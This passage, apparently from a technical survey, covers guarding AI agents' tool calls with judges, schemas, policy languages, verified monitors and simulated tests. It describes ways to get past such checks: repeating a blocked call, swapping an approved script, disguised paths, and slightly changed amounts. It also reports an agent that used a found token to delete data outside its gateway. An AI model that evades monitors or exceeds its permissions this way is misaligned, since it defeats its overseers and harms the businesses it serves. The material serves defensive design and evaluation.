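The acceptance threshold then matters much more. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a judge can rank values well and still block too many correct ones. The 80% threshold that Ma and colleagues used to compare judges would make a poor gate because it rejects one correct value in five. If the rejections were independent, a correct refund with three arguments would pass only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

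A threshold for live calls should reflect the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a call is correct, $W$ the cost of running a wrong call and $B$ the cost of blocking a correct one. Running the call has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $pB$, so the gate should let the call run only if

$$p > \frac{W}{W+B}$$

If a wrong refund loses the shop $120 and a needless block costs $5 of staff time, the judge should allow a refund only when it estimates at least a 96% chance that the call is correct. If a mistaken order lookup costs only 10 cents, a 2% chance is enough. A single threshold for every tool would therefore be too strict for reads or too lax for payments.

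This calculation works only if the judge's scores are real probabilities. If a judge gives many correct values a score of about 0.002, its scores are not probabilities, so a shop would need to label a sample of its own calls and choose thresholds from the errors it observes. The sample should include calls whose values come from defaults and long records, since testing only easy, visible values would make the judge look more reliable than it is.

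Delay also matters more when a customer is waiting. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 on general judging tasks, which did not include tool calls. Jev was less accurate when it had to work out the answer instead of reading it from the text. They therefore accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and passed the rest to GPT-6. In one test, this method sent 31% of cases to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything. On two new, harder sets of tasks, the method had to send 74% of cases to GPT-6 to match its accuracy.

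This arrangement helps only if the fast judge's confidence is low when it is wrong. In the hidden-entry test, judges including Jev tended to favour a wrong value because it was visible. If a judge's confidence in such a value is high, the refund goes ahead without a second check. A shop could reduce this risk by using the fast judge alone for reads and sending every large payment to a slower check.

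A gate must also handle repeated attempts. Some model judges change their verdict on identical input, which is one reason LiveMCPBench scores varied between runs. If a judge wrongly approves a bad refund one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 27% chance of getting the refund approved. Software can prevent this by storing the first verdict and applying it to any identical call, but an agent that changes the amount slightly would get a new verdict.

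Ma and colleagues recommend keeping each derived note with its scores so that a reviewer can see why the judge accepted a value. For high-stakes calls, they advise using a person or a check that does not depend on the judge. A verdict that a call is correct does not establish whether the user authorised it, which permission classifiers are meant to assess.

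## What schemas, policy rules and proofs can guarantee

Fixed rules are more predictable than a model judge because a program that compares a refund with a fixed limit gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the conversation was. But a rule guarantees only what it checks, and the simplest rules check only the form of a call.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

Schema validation checks a call after the model has written it. A program parses the JSON and checks that the required parameters are present, that each value has the right type, and that any parameter limited to a fixed list has a value from that list. JSON schemas allow extra fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. The Model Context Protocol recommends this setting even for tools that take no parameters, because a plain object schema would accept any fields.

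Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token $t$ a probability $p(t)$. Before each choice, a program works out the set $V$ of tokens that could still lead to valid output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

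$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} & \text{if } t \in V \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After `"amount":`, the set of allowed tokens contains digits but no quotation mark, so the model can't write "fifty-four". Inside the currency field, the set contains only tokens that begin one of the listed codes. The finished call will fit the schema unless the model hits a length limit and stops halfway.

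The $174 refund passes both checks. The schema allows either 5 or 1 as the first digit, so it does not make 54 more likely than 174. Constrained decoding can even hide the fact that the model lacks the correct amount. The model might otherwise have written "unknown", which a validator would reject, but if the schema requires a number, the model will write one and the call will look normal.

### Stricter checks on the payload

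A developer can tighten the schema:

```json
{"order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$"},
 "amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 200},
 "currency": {"enum": ["USD", "EUR"]}}
```

These limits reject a negative refund, a refund of $54,000 and a currency that the shop doesn't use. They still accept $174, and order A-9999 even if no such order exists. The software has to look up the order to check that it exists. It can then also compare the amount with the order's total, but $174 would pass because it doesn't exceed that total. A safer design removes the amount from the payload. If the tool is `refund_item(order_id, item_id)`, the software looks up the $54 itself, and the agent can overpay only by naming the wrong item.

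An order may exist but belong to someone else. The MCP specification discusses this problem for handles, which are identifiers, such as a shopping basket's number, that one call returns and later calls pass back. It warns that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

Free-form database commands are the hardest payloads to check. One example tool in the specification, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a query, both plain strings. Its schema accepts any command in SQL, the standard database language, including one that deletes every order. A parameterised query fixes the command in advance and leaves gaps for values:

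```sql
UPDATE orders SET address = ?
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The agent supplies the address and the order number, and the shop's software fills in the customer from the login. The database treats each value as data, so an "address" that contains SQL can't alter the command. The agent can no longer delete the table or change another customer's order, though it can still enter the wrong address. However, developers must write a query for every operation in advance. A shop could keep free-form SQL for reading, with a read-only credential.

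### The reference monitor

A check is useless if the agent can bypass it. A *reference monitor* is a component outside the model that decides whether each call may run. It must meet four conditions: every call passes through it, the model cannot alter it, it applies its rules correctly, and it blocks calls if it fails.

Developers can easily leave a route around the monitor. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every request unless a policy permits it. The gateway covers only the requests that pass through it. A gateway in front of PocketOS's approved tools would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent sent its request from the command line with a token it had found.

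Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach can also be difficult. The Python interface of the policy system in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) relies on the agent not running its own code in the same process. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao also warn that no monitor would work if a programming mistake made the agent's software log the monitor's refusal as an error and then run the tool anyway.

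A monitor that blocks calls when it fails will stop legitimate refunds during an outage. If it lets calls through instead, an attacker could crash the monitor to get unchecked refunds.

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, puts the check in a *pre-call hook*, a function that the agent's software runs before each tool call and waits for. In this design, the Open Agent Passport, each agent has a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits. For a proposed refund, the hook:

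1. refuses if the passport is not active;
2. refuses if the passport does not list refunds among the agent's capabilities;
3. looks up the policy for refunds, and refuses if there is none;
4. refuses if the passport's level of identity verification is too low for that policy;
5. compares the amount, currency and reason code with the passport's limits, and refuses if any rule is broken;
6. sends the call to a person if the passport requires approval, and otherwise allows it.

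The hook signs a record of every decision and returns the reason for a refusal so the agent can explain it to the customer. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the cloud service, excluding network time. If the service is unavailable, the hook refuses the call, although operators can switch off this behavior during development or migration.

Uchibeke gives a short proof that the procedure always reaches a decision, and reaches the same one for the same inputs. The paper also claims that an agent cannot bypass the procedure, but this assumes that the agent's software calls the hook every time. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system. In its public attack contest, all 879 attempts to extract money failed under the strictest policy, which is unsurprising because that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0.

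### A refund rule and the state it needs

A complete rule for the shop would use the caller, the tool, the arguments and what has already happened. In plain pseudocode:

```text
when an agent proposes refund_order(order_id, amount, currency):

  DENY unless the caller is the support agent
  DENY unless the customer has passed the identity check
  DENY unless order_id exists and belongs to that customer
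  DENY unless currency is the currency of the order
  DENY unless 0 < amount <= order total - earlier refunds on it
  DENY unless the customer has an unused "yes" to exactly this
       order, amount and currency
  DENY if the customer's refunds today + amount > $300
  ASK a supervisor if amount > $100
  ALLOW otherwise

for any call that no rule covers: DENY
```

The $54 refund is allowed only after the customer passes the identity check and agrees to the refund. A $174 refund to a customer who absent-mindedly said yes goes to a supervisor because of its size, but the rule can't detect that the customer wanted only the headset refunded.

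Several of these conditions depend on history, which the payload doesn't contain. Trusted software has to record that history. It would set an `identity_verified` flag when the identity lookup returns a match, and store the exact refund the customer agreed to. If the flag were an argument that the agent filled in, a confused or manipulated agent could wrongly set it to `true`.

Running totals need stored state for the same reason. Six refunds of $54 each look acceptable one at a time, but together they come to $324. The fixed rules in the Open Agent Passport don't add up earlier payments. Its example passport sets a daily cap of $25,000, but the published procedure compares only the current call's parameters with the passport's limits. Uchibeke acknowledges that a series of small transfers could exceed a combined limit, and a draft of the next version adds running totals.

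A monitor that stores a running total has to check and update it in a single step, or simultaneous calls can together exceed the limit. Suppose a customer has already received $150 today and two requests for $100 refunds arrive at the same moment. Each check reads $150, calculates $250 and approves the refund, so the customer ends up with $350.

A call limit also needs a rule for what happens when a tool fails. Agenra counts a call against the limit before the tool runs and does not restore the allowance after a failure. This is the cautious choice when a payment system times out, because the refund may have gone through. But if the refund failed, the customer has to wait until somebody grants a new allowance. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, instead restores the user's allowance when a message fails. That is sensible for chat messages, since a duplicate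 does little harm.

### Allow, ask or deny

A policy check needs a third outcome besides approval and denial because some calls are legitimate but too risky to approve automatically. The pseudocode applies every denial rule before it requests a supervisor, so staff never have to review a refund that the rules forbid. Agenra similarly gives an explicit denial priority over its "Pause" outcome, which holds a call until some requirement is met.

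*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes how IBM's CUGA agent asks for approval. The agent writes a short program to carry out its task, and CUGA scans that program for the names of sensitive tools. If it finds one, it pauses the run until a person confirms, unless the operator has configured automatic approval. Some of CUGA's other policies depend on how closely a request's wording resembles a stored description, so rephrasing the request can change the result. In a simulated attack, a reworded request gets past the guard against harmful requests, but the approval step stops the agent from dropping a database.

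An approval also has to apply to one specific call. If a supervisor approves a $120 refund and the agent then changes the order number, the approval should no longer count. Agenra ties each approval to the operation and its exact arguments, and marks it as used before the tool runs. If the agent produces a document again, the new copy needs fresh approval even if it is identical. The system can check that an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer judged well.

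### Cedar and rules about a single request

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing authorisation rules. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule permits or forbids an action, names who may do what to which resource, and can add conditions beginning with "when" or "unless". AWS brought it to agents through a gateway feature that became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The main example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* concerns refunds. Without the technical identifiers, it reads:

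```text
permit (a logged-in user, the refund tool, this gateway)
when   { username == "John" && amount < 500 }
```

The gateway allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. The username comes from a login token that the model cannot change, but the model supplies the amount in its call. The gateway also removes a tool from the list the agent receives if the policy would always deny it.

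Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. AWS's *Schema constraints* states that a rule for an agent tool can use the caller's identity and the tool's inputs but no other context, although one example on AWS's blog also uses the current time. A limit on a single refund is therefore easy to write. The shop would have to track the day's total elsewhere to limit it, for example in the refund tool itself.

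Cedar policies are simple enough for software to analyse completely. The analyser turns the rules into mathematical formulas and can check them against every possible request, which no number of test cases could do. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they block every refund to a gold customer.

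The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception to "limited-edition products and more than 200 items". An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, because the added condition narrows the exception, even though it looks stricter.

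### CaMeL and the origin of a value

Two refund calls can have identical payloads even if the customer supplied the order number in one and an attacker planted it in a product review in the other. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks this difference. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, describes CaMeL's method. One model writes a plan as a small program. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but cannot send instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.

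When the program reaches a tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could deny any refund whose order number came from a product review. It could also deny any email that would send a customer's address to someone who isn't on the address's list of permitted readers.

A value from a trusted source can still be the wrong value. The $174 comes from the shop's own order record, which is trusted, so a rule that checks where values come from would accept it.

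*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are hard to analyse before they run, even though they use a restricted form of Python, and recommends a purpose-built language instead. CaMeL's policies are also harder to analyse than Cedar's because they are written in general Python code, which can do almost anything.

### What Agenra's proofs cover

Agenra combines rules about where data comes from with memory of earlier calls. Much of its core is verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the main example, an agent may email Alice a public summary of a private report, but only once. The email's text must come from the `Sanitize` tool, which selects the public fields, and the address must match the one returned by a designated directory lookup. Each email must also satisfy two lists of permissions, one from the user and one set by the application.

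The Lean proofs cover task sequences of any length, including ones the researchers did not test. Under the system's assumptions, no permission can be used beyond its quota, even when tools fail. An address can come only from the designated lookup, and if a later lookup returns a conflicting address, the monitor stops accepting either address for the rest of the task. Each approval can be used at most once. The deployed monitor runs the same Lean functions that many of the proofs describe, which removes one common gap between a verified design and the software in use.

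The assumptions are substantial:

- The monitor handles one call at a time.
- The Python code that translates policies and passes calls to tools works correctly, although Lean has not verified it.
- Each tool does only what its developer declared. In one test, the developers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it really had, and the monitor let through a deletion that nobody had declared.
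- `Sanitize` really does remove the private fields, and the directory returns Alice's real address.

The Lean core adds little delay. Tasks of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds at the median, about twice as long as with an unverified Python version.

Agenra's most unusual proofs concern changes to a policy. Widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose a shop's agent has two permissions, which the monitor tries in order: one refund for the keyboard, then one for the headset. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent refunds the headset first, that uses up the wider permission. The remaining permission covers only the headset, so the monitor rejects the keyboard refund but would allow a second refund on the headset.

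The system can certify that a change to a policy preserves every sequence of calls the old policy allowed. Of 51 changes the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that did not. Certification does not establish that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every previously allowed sequence but also permits a second email.

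None of these proofs covers a missing rule. Agenra's original policy for the report task required the email's text to be public, but not that it come from `Sanitize`, so public text from an unrelated source could go to Alice. When the researchers replayed calls recorded from live agents, the monitor worked exactly as proved, but the policy admitted five calls of this kind. They added a rule about the text's origin, which rejected all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways to complete the task.

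The new rule also had a gap. It required the text to come from `Sanitize` but did not restrict the tool's input, so an agent could pass an attacker's text through `Sanitize` and then send it. Another rule closed that gap. No monitor could have derived either rule from the policy it had.

Shivakumar and colleagues also built the report task on CaMeL's policy engine, without its planner. This version and the Agenra version both agreed with a separate statement of the requirements on all 416 cases. The CaMeL version was shorter, with 70 lines compared with Agenra's 116, including declarations. But it had 13 branches compared with Agenra's three, because the developers had to write the quota and approval records by hand. The same team wrote both versions, so the comparison does not show which system other developers would find easier.

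| System | What a rule can use | Outcomes | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport 1.0 | The call's parameters and fixed limits | Allow, deny, escalate (not yet implemented in the reference version) | Not in the published procedure |
| Cedar in AWS's gateway | The caller's identity and the tool's inputs | Allow, deny | No |
| CaMeL | Arguments, their sources and permitted readers | Allow, deny | Only with added code |
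| Agenra | Arguments, origins, earlier calls and remaining quota | Allow, pause, deny | Counts of uses |

Even Agenra couldn't express the shop's $300 daily limit directly, because its quotas count uses instead of dollars and do not reset at midnight. The shop could approximate the limit by allowing three refunds of at most $100 each, but it would then refuse a customer's fourth refund even if all four were for $10.

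### Why a tool's own label is not proof

Policies often treat reads and writes differently, so enforcing them requires knowing which tools write. MCP's hints can indicate this, but they can be false, either through malice or because a later update added a write and nobody changed the label. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

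This limitation was controversial from the start. According to a Model Context Protocol post on the history of the hints, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the original review how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted software to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The compromise let each application decide how much weight to give the hints.

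A hint is more useful when the same company runs both the agent and the tool. The company can then skip confirmation for its own tools that are labeled read-only, or combine the labels with other evidence in a policy engine. It still has to restrict a tool's credential to read access to guarantee that the tool can't change data.

Even an accurate label describes only one tool. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the same agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages. The post therefore favours labels that help software assess combinations of tools, and lists several proposals for them.

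### Can anyone write a complete policy?

The main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can write down everything an agent must not do. Natural-language policies contain exceptions and unstated assumptions, and agents find routes that the policy writers never considered. Agenra's example supports the objection, because it is small and was written by experts in policy languages, yet it still has omissions.

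Denying by default protects only against a missing permission. If the shop forgets to write a rule for gift cards, the agent can't issue any, and staff will soon notice and add one. But if someone writes a refund rule and forgets the identity check, the rule permits refunds to unverified customers, and nobody receives an error message.

Another reply is to let a model write the rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a model to convert an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. A fixed program checks the resulting rules for syntax errors, contradictions and references to tools that don't exist, and a model judge compares them with the original text. They tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had coded 23 of those rules by hand, and the generated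 policy covered more.

Wider coverage can also mean blocking too much. The researchers replayed 86 recorded runs in which an agent under the hand-coded rules had attempted a write during ordinary tasks. The generated policy would have blocked 85 of them. Two of its rules fired most often, one requiring confirmation and one requiring the agent to restate the patient's details. The researchers measured coverage, not usefulness, so it is unclear how many of those writes were legitimate. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too restrictive.

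Formal analysis can catch some mistakes in the rules, whether a person or a model wrote them. AWS offers a strict mode that rejects a new policy if the analyser finds any problem. However, the analyser compares rules with each other and with the tools' schemas, so it can't check whether they match what the company wanted. In AWS's own refund example, the documentation states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule is `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid and free of contradictions, so there is nothing for an analyser to flag. AWS advises users to verify that generated policies match their requirements.

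To find such errors, someone has to compare the policy with a separate account of what should happen. A shop could collect past refunds, have staff who did not write the policy mark which ones it should allow, and run them through the rules. The collection needs both legitimate and forbidden refunds so that the shop can measure false blocks as well as misses. Agenra's analyser has a similar safeguard. It labels a result "vacuous" instead of safe if it finds no violation but also no way to complete the task.

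## Simulated tests of rules that block unauthorised writes

Researchers test a policy check by putting it between an agent and a simulated company, then counting the forbidden actions that get through and the tasks that the agent completes. A proof can show that the check enforces its rules, but not that the agent can still do its job under them.

### Blocking every write until the customer is verified

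*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested one rule that blocks all writes until the agent has verified the customer's identity. The agents handled 97 bank support tasks from τ-Knowledge, an extension of τ-bench in which the agent works from a large collection of company documents.

They enforced the rule in two ways. In the *phase design*, software moved the agent through fixed phases, from greeting the customer through verification and planning to execution. Each phase allowed only some of the tools, and if the agent reached execution without verifying the customer, the software returned it to the verification phase. The *precondition gate* let the agent use any tool in any order, except that it intercepted any write that came before a successful verification and told the agent to verify the customer first.

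The results with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent were:

| Agent | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.3% (4 of 93) | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Fixed phases | 4.4% (4 of 90) | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Precondition gate | 0% (0 of 96) | 0.490 | $0.022 |

The gated agent made 467 writes, none of them before verification. A working gate should produce that result, so task success is more informative. The rise from 0.462 to 0.490 could easily be chance, since each agent tried each task once and a repeat run with this model could shift the score by about three tasks. The fall to 0.200 is far too large to be explained by that variation.

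The phase design failed because it checked the agent's phase instead of the write itself. Software inferred the phase from the conversation, and when the inference was wrong, an early write could go through. The phases also hindered the agent by withholding tools and requiring a particular kind of reply. The share of writes with the right arguments fell from 72.2% to 53.3%, and runs in which the agent repeated a failing call at least four times in a row became six times as common. If a customer asks about a second order halfway through a refund, the phase design has to infer the phase again, while the gate only has to look up whether the customer has passed the identity check.

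The gate could prevent few violations in this test, because the ungated agent broke the rule in only four tasks. The researchers did not try the gate with Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote too early in 41.7% of tasks, so the gate's effect on an agent that breaks the rule more often is unknown. The agent also received exactly the documents each task required, which a deployed agent would have to find. Although the gated agent always met the verification requirement, it failed about half of its tasks.

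Violation rates, like task scores, depend on the model that plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash wrote too early in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer, but in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. Lim and colleagues think GPT-4o mini, the weaker simulator, did less to move the identity check along, so more conversations reached a write without one.

### A model that decides when to unlock a tool

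Many policies require several steps in a fixed order, and some of those steps involve no write by the agent. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, classified the requirements in τ²-bench's policies and found that 54% of those for telecom involved ordered steps, compared with under 5% for airline and retail. An agent helping a customer fix a phone has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to change and check that the change worked. The customer makes the change, so a gate on the agent's writes may have nothing to block.

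In PolicyGuide, a model first converts the company's policy into a graph of steps, 104 of them for retail. Each time the customer sends a message, another model, the verifier, reads the conversation and finds the first incomplete step. It then tells the agent what to do next and lists the write tools whose conditions are met. For a refund, the agent would have to check the customer's identity and then get an explicit yes before the verifier unlocked the refund tool. The verifier accepts customers' word about their own choices, but it needs a tool result for facts such as whether an order has arrived.

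Software stores the agent's position in the graph and the list of unlocked tools, but in the version Kang and colleagues tested, the lock is only advisory. It stops the first unauthorised write after each customer message and asks the verifier for a correction. Any further writes go through until the customer sends another message. This keeps the conversation moving, but an agent can issue a blocked refund by repeating it. The researchers forced such retries from 13 saved conversations, and every one succeeded.

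With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuide raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four of its runs from 46.0% to 62.0% for airline tasks and from 19.3% to 61.4% for telecom tasks. The retail gain, from 59.6% to 61.4%, could be due to chance. The verifier adds $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and makes conversations take more than five times as long.

The security test used 20 airline tasks in which a simulated customer lied to obtain a forbidden change. Attacks succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide and 20.0% without it, or about 7 and 16 of 80. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same team that checks only writes, allowed 12.5%, or 10 of 80. The difference of about three attacks between the two systems is too small to show which is better. On ordinary airline tasks where the agent had to prevent a forbidden change, PolicyGuard succeeded in every run,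 while PolicyGuide succeeded in all four runs on 91.7% of tasks. A simple check on writes therefore seems about as good as PolicyGuide at stopping forbidden changes.

PolicyGuide's clearer advantage is in following procedure. Two of the researchers wrote a separate list of required steps for the telecom tasks. The unguided agent reached the right outcome in 79 of 160 runs and followed every required step in 28 of those. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right outcome in 142 runs and followed every step in 90 of those. It still skipped a step or took one out of order in more than a third of its successful runs.

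### A policy written for each task

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new policy for every task because a personal assistant's job isn't fixed. A company's refund policy is the same for every customer, but a personal assistant may need to send money for one request when doing so during another would be theft.

A model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent opens any email, web page or file. Text that an attacker has planted in those sources may still take over the agent, but it comes too late to change the policy. In Sapien's notation, a policy for "refund the damaged headset on order A-1182" might be:

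```text
get_order(order_id="A-1182")@order
  . refund_order(order_id="A-1182",
                 amount=PREDICATE(is_headset_price))
```

The dot means "then", and `@order` saves the order record. The model also writes `is_headset_price`, a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the headset's price in that record. The policy would reject a refund of $174, any refund issued before the lookup, and a second refund of $54.

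Sapien enforces what the user asked for but does not check whether the user is entitled to it. A customer who requests a refund on a stranger's order would get a policy that permits the refund, so a shop would still need its own rules.

The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and could fool any model that judged untrusted text. They then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy would permit and that would achieve the attacker's goal. They did not measure how often planted text fooled an agent. This is a demanding test because the agent's own resistance to attack is not counted as a defence. For comparison, they used an allowlist, a generated list of the tools that each task may use.

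| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 short tasks, four models | 949 per model | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 108 long tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 of those tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

A list of permitted tools offers little protection on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent wrote. A rule can specify an email's recipient, but it can't distinguish a faithful summary from a misleading one. Sapien can use a model to compare the summary with the original, though the test assumed that this check would fail.

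Delegated tasks are another exception. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", Sapien cannot write the full policy until the agent has fetched the list, so it generates the missing part later from the list's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the list, as if its text were part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore shape the policy.

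Sapien reduced task success slightly. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures occurred because the policy generator guessed at data it had not seen. One rule used the name "London Luxury Hotel", for example, but the database listed "London Luxury". Agents often couldn't recover from such a block on AgentDojo, where 11 of the 20 runs with a blocked call failed. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with a policy and 548 without one. On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took most of the running time.

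### Separating the proposal from the approval

An agent can also alter an action after somebody approves it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) adapts an old accounting control that bars anyone from both proposing and approving a sensitive operation. Here, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it if allowed, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, the policy or the log.

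Jing wrote 313 test cases for an agent working on a Windows computer:

| Group | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Editing a file in the agent's own workspace |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Deleting a protected file |
| Disguised attacks | 122 | Reaching a protected file through an unusual form of its path |
| Attacks on approvals | 31 | Changing a script after its approval |
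| Faults | 32 | Removing the policy file to see whether the system still blocks calls |

The 117 disguised attacks that could run succeeded 98.3% of the time without controls and 7.7% of the time with the full system. The full system also blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). Much of the protection came from an operating-system sandbox that restricts where programs can write, and 30.8% of the attacks succeeded without it. The full system also wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations, which matches 17 of the 74 open ones. This figure counts every request for human approval as approved, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent answers its own requests.

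The 7.7% is an estimate from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against a real sandbox, 66 of them tested it, and 5 of those had an effect. That rate, 7.6%, is close to the estimate, but none of the five attacks was among those the model had predicted would succeed. The overall rate is therefore better supported than any claim about which attacks the system stops.

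The attacks on approvals showed that the gate in the first version of the system approved a description of the action without checking the file that would run. An agent could get a harmless script approved, replace its contents and run the new version. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact bytes approved. The gate computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. Adding the executor's check raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% (19 of 31) to 90.3% (28 of 31). With the check in place, none of the seven live attacks ran. Jing later found that an agent could reuse an old approval, and made each approval valid only once.

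Agenra's approvals prevent two refund errors. An approval for "a refund on A-1182" that omitted the amount would let the agent pay $174, and one that never expired would let it pay $54 twice.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

Written instructions are cheaper than these systems and can reduce violations. When Lim and colleagues added written procedures to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt, the share of tasks with an early write fell from 41.7% to 15.6%, but task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The procedures made no significant difference to models that already followed the rule. When Kang and colleagues removed PolicyGuide's verifier and put its graph in the agent's prompt instead, the share of 40 retail tasks completed in all four runs fell from 57.5% to 35.0%.

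Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and then had them judge 150 cases five times each. By Jing's count, they permitted 94.7% of the disguised attacks. But Jing again counted a request for approval as permission, so a model that followed the instruction could still count as a failure. The models' inconsistency is a sounder argument against relying on them, because five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero.

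Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared instructions directly with enforcement. Developers often put a file of rules in a project for coding agents to read. Dhuri wrote one of 278 words and gave agents tasks designed to tempt them. In some, the agent's token had expired or was for the wrong environment, and a more powerful token sat in a file that the task did not require, much as at PocketOS. Between the agents and a simulated service was a gate that had a fixed list of forbidden requests.

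Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all of them. In 45 runs without a gate, forbidden requests reached the service seven times, and the service refused three of them. Because of a mistake in the script, agents with the rules file and agents with no file always ran behind the gate, while the ungated runs all used a neutral file with no rules in it. The experiment therefore shows that the gate worked, but not whether the rules file changes what an agent tries to do.

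The rules file may have made one agent less likely to try to use a powerful token. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used the powerful token in all five runs without the file. With the file, it tried to use such a token in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked it. Five runs in each condition are too few to confirm this effect.

The rules file also did some harm. One line required protection against duplicate requests, with payments as an example. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applied it to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents Dhuri tested on these tasks read the line more narrowly and lost little or nothing. A gate applies the same limit to every agent, but someone must be able to list the forbidden requests in advance.

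### Misfiring patterns and shared authors

Fixed rules can also block legitimate work, especially when they look for a pattern that usually signals danger. SafeClaw-R, a safety system for AI assistants, blocked 7 of 205 safe cases (3.4%). At that rate, a shop whose agent makes 10,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 340 of them blocked.

The programs that Dhuri used to find bugs in the agents' code raised 31 warnings, all of them false. Fourteen concerned a harmless comparison of payment identifiers in a file that also contained decimal numbers. Pattern matching can also miss attacks. In Jing's test, a gate that only matched the text of commands let through 43.6% of the disguised attacks, because there are many ways to write the same command or file path.

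The researchers who wrote the rules usually wrote the tests as well. The precondition gate and the measure of its success use the same definition of an early write, so only a programming error could have produced a violation. Jing wrote the policy, the gate and all 313 cases. The tests still uncovered four programming faults that a design review had missed, but an author who overlooks a danger will leave it out of both the rules and the tests. Sapien's results on AgentDojo are less exposed to this problem because other researchers chose the attackers' goals, whereas Sapien's own team wrote the goals for Toolathlon.

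The simulated tools also tend to be more narrowly defined than many real ones. AgentDojo gives an agent between 11 and 28 tools at a time, and most have a narrow purpose. Toolathlon has more than 600, but Tiffany and colleagues switched off the one that runs arbitrary Python code and required Sapien to restrict terminal commands. Rules like theirs can check the amount in a refund call, but not what an arbitrary program will do. Coding agents, including the one at PocketOS, rely on tools that run such programs.

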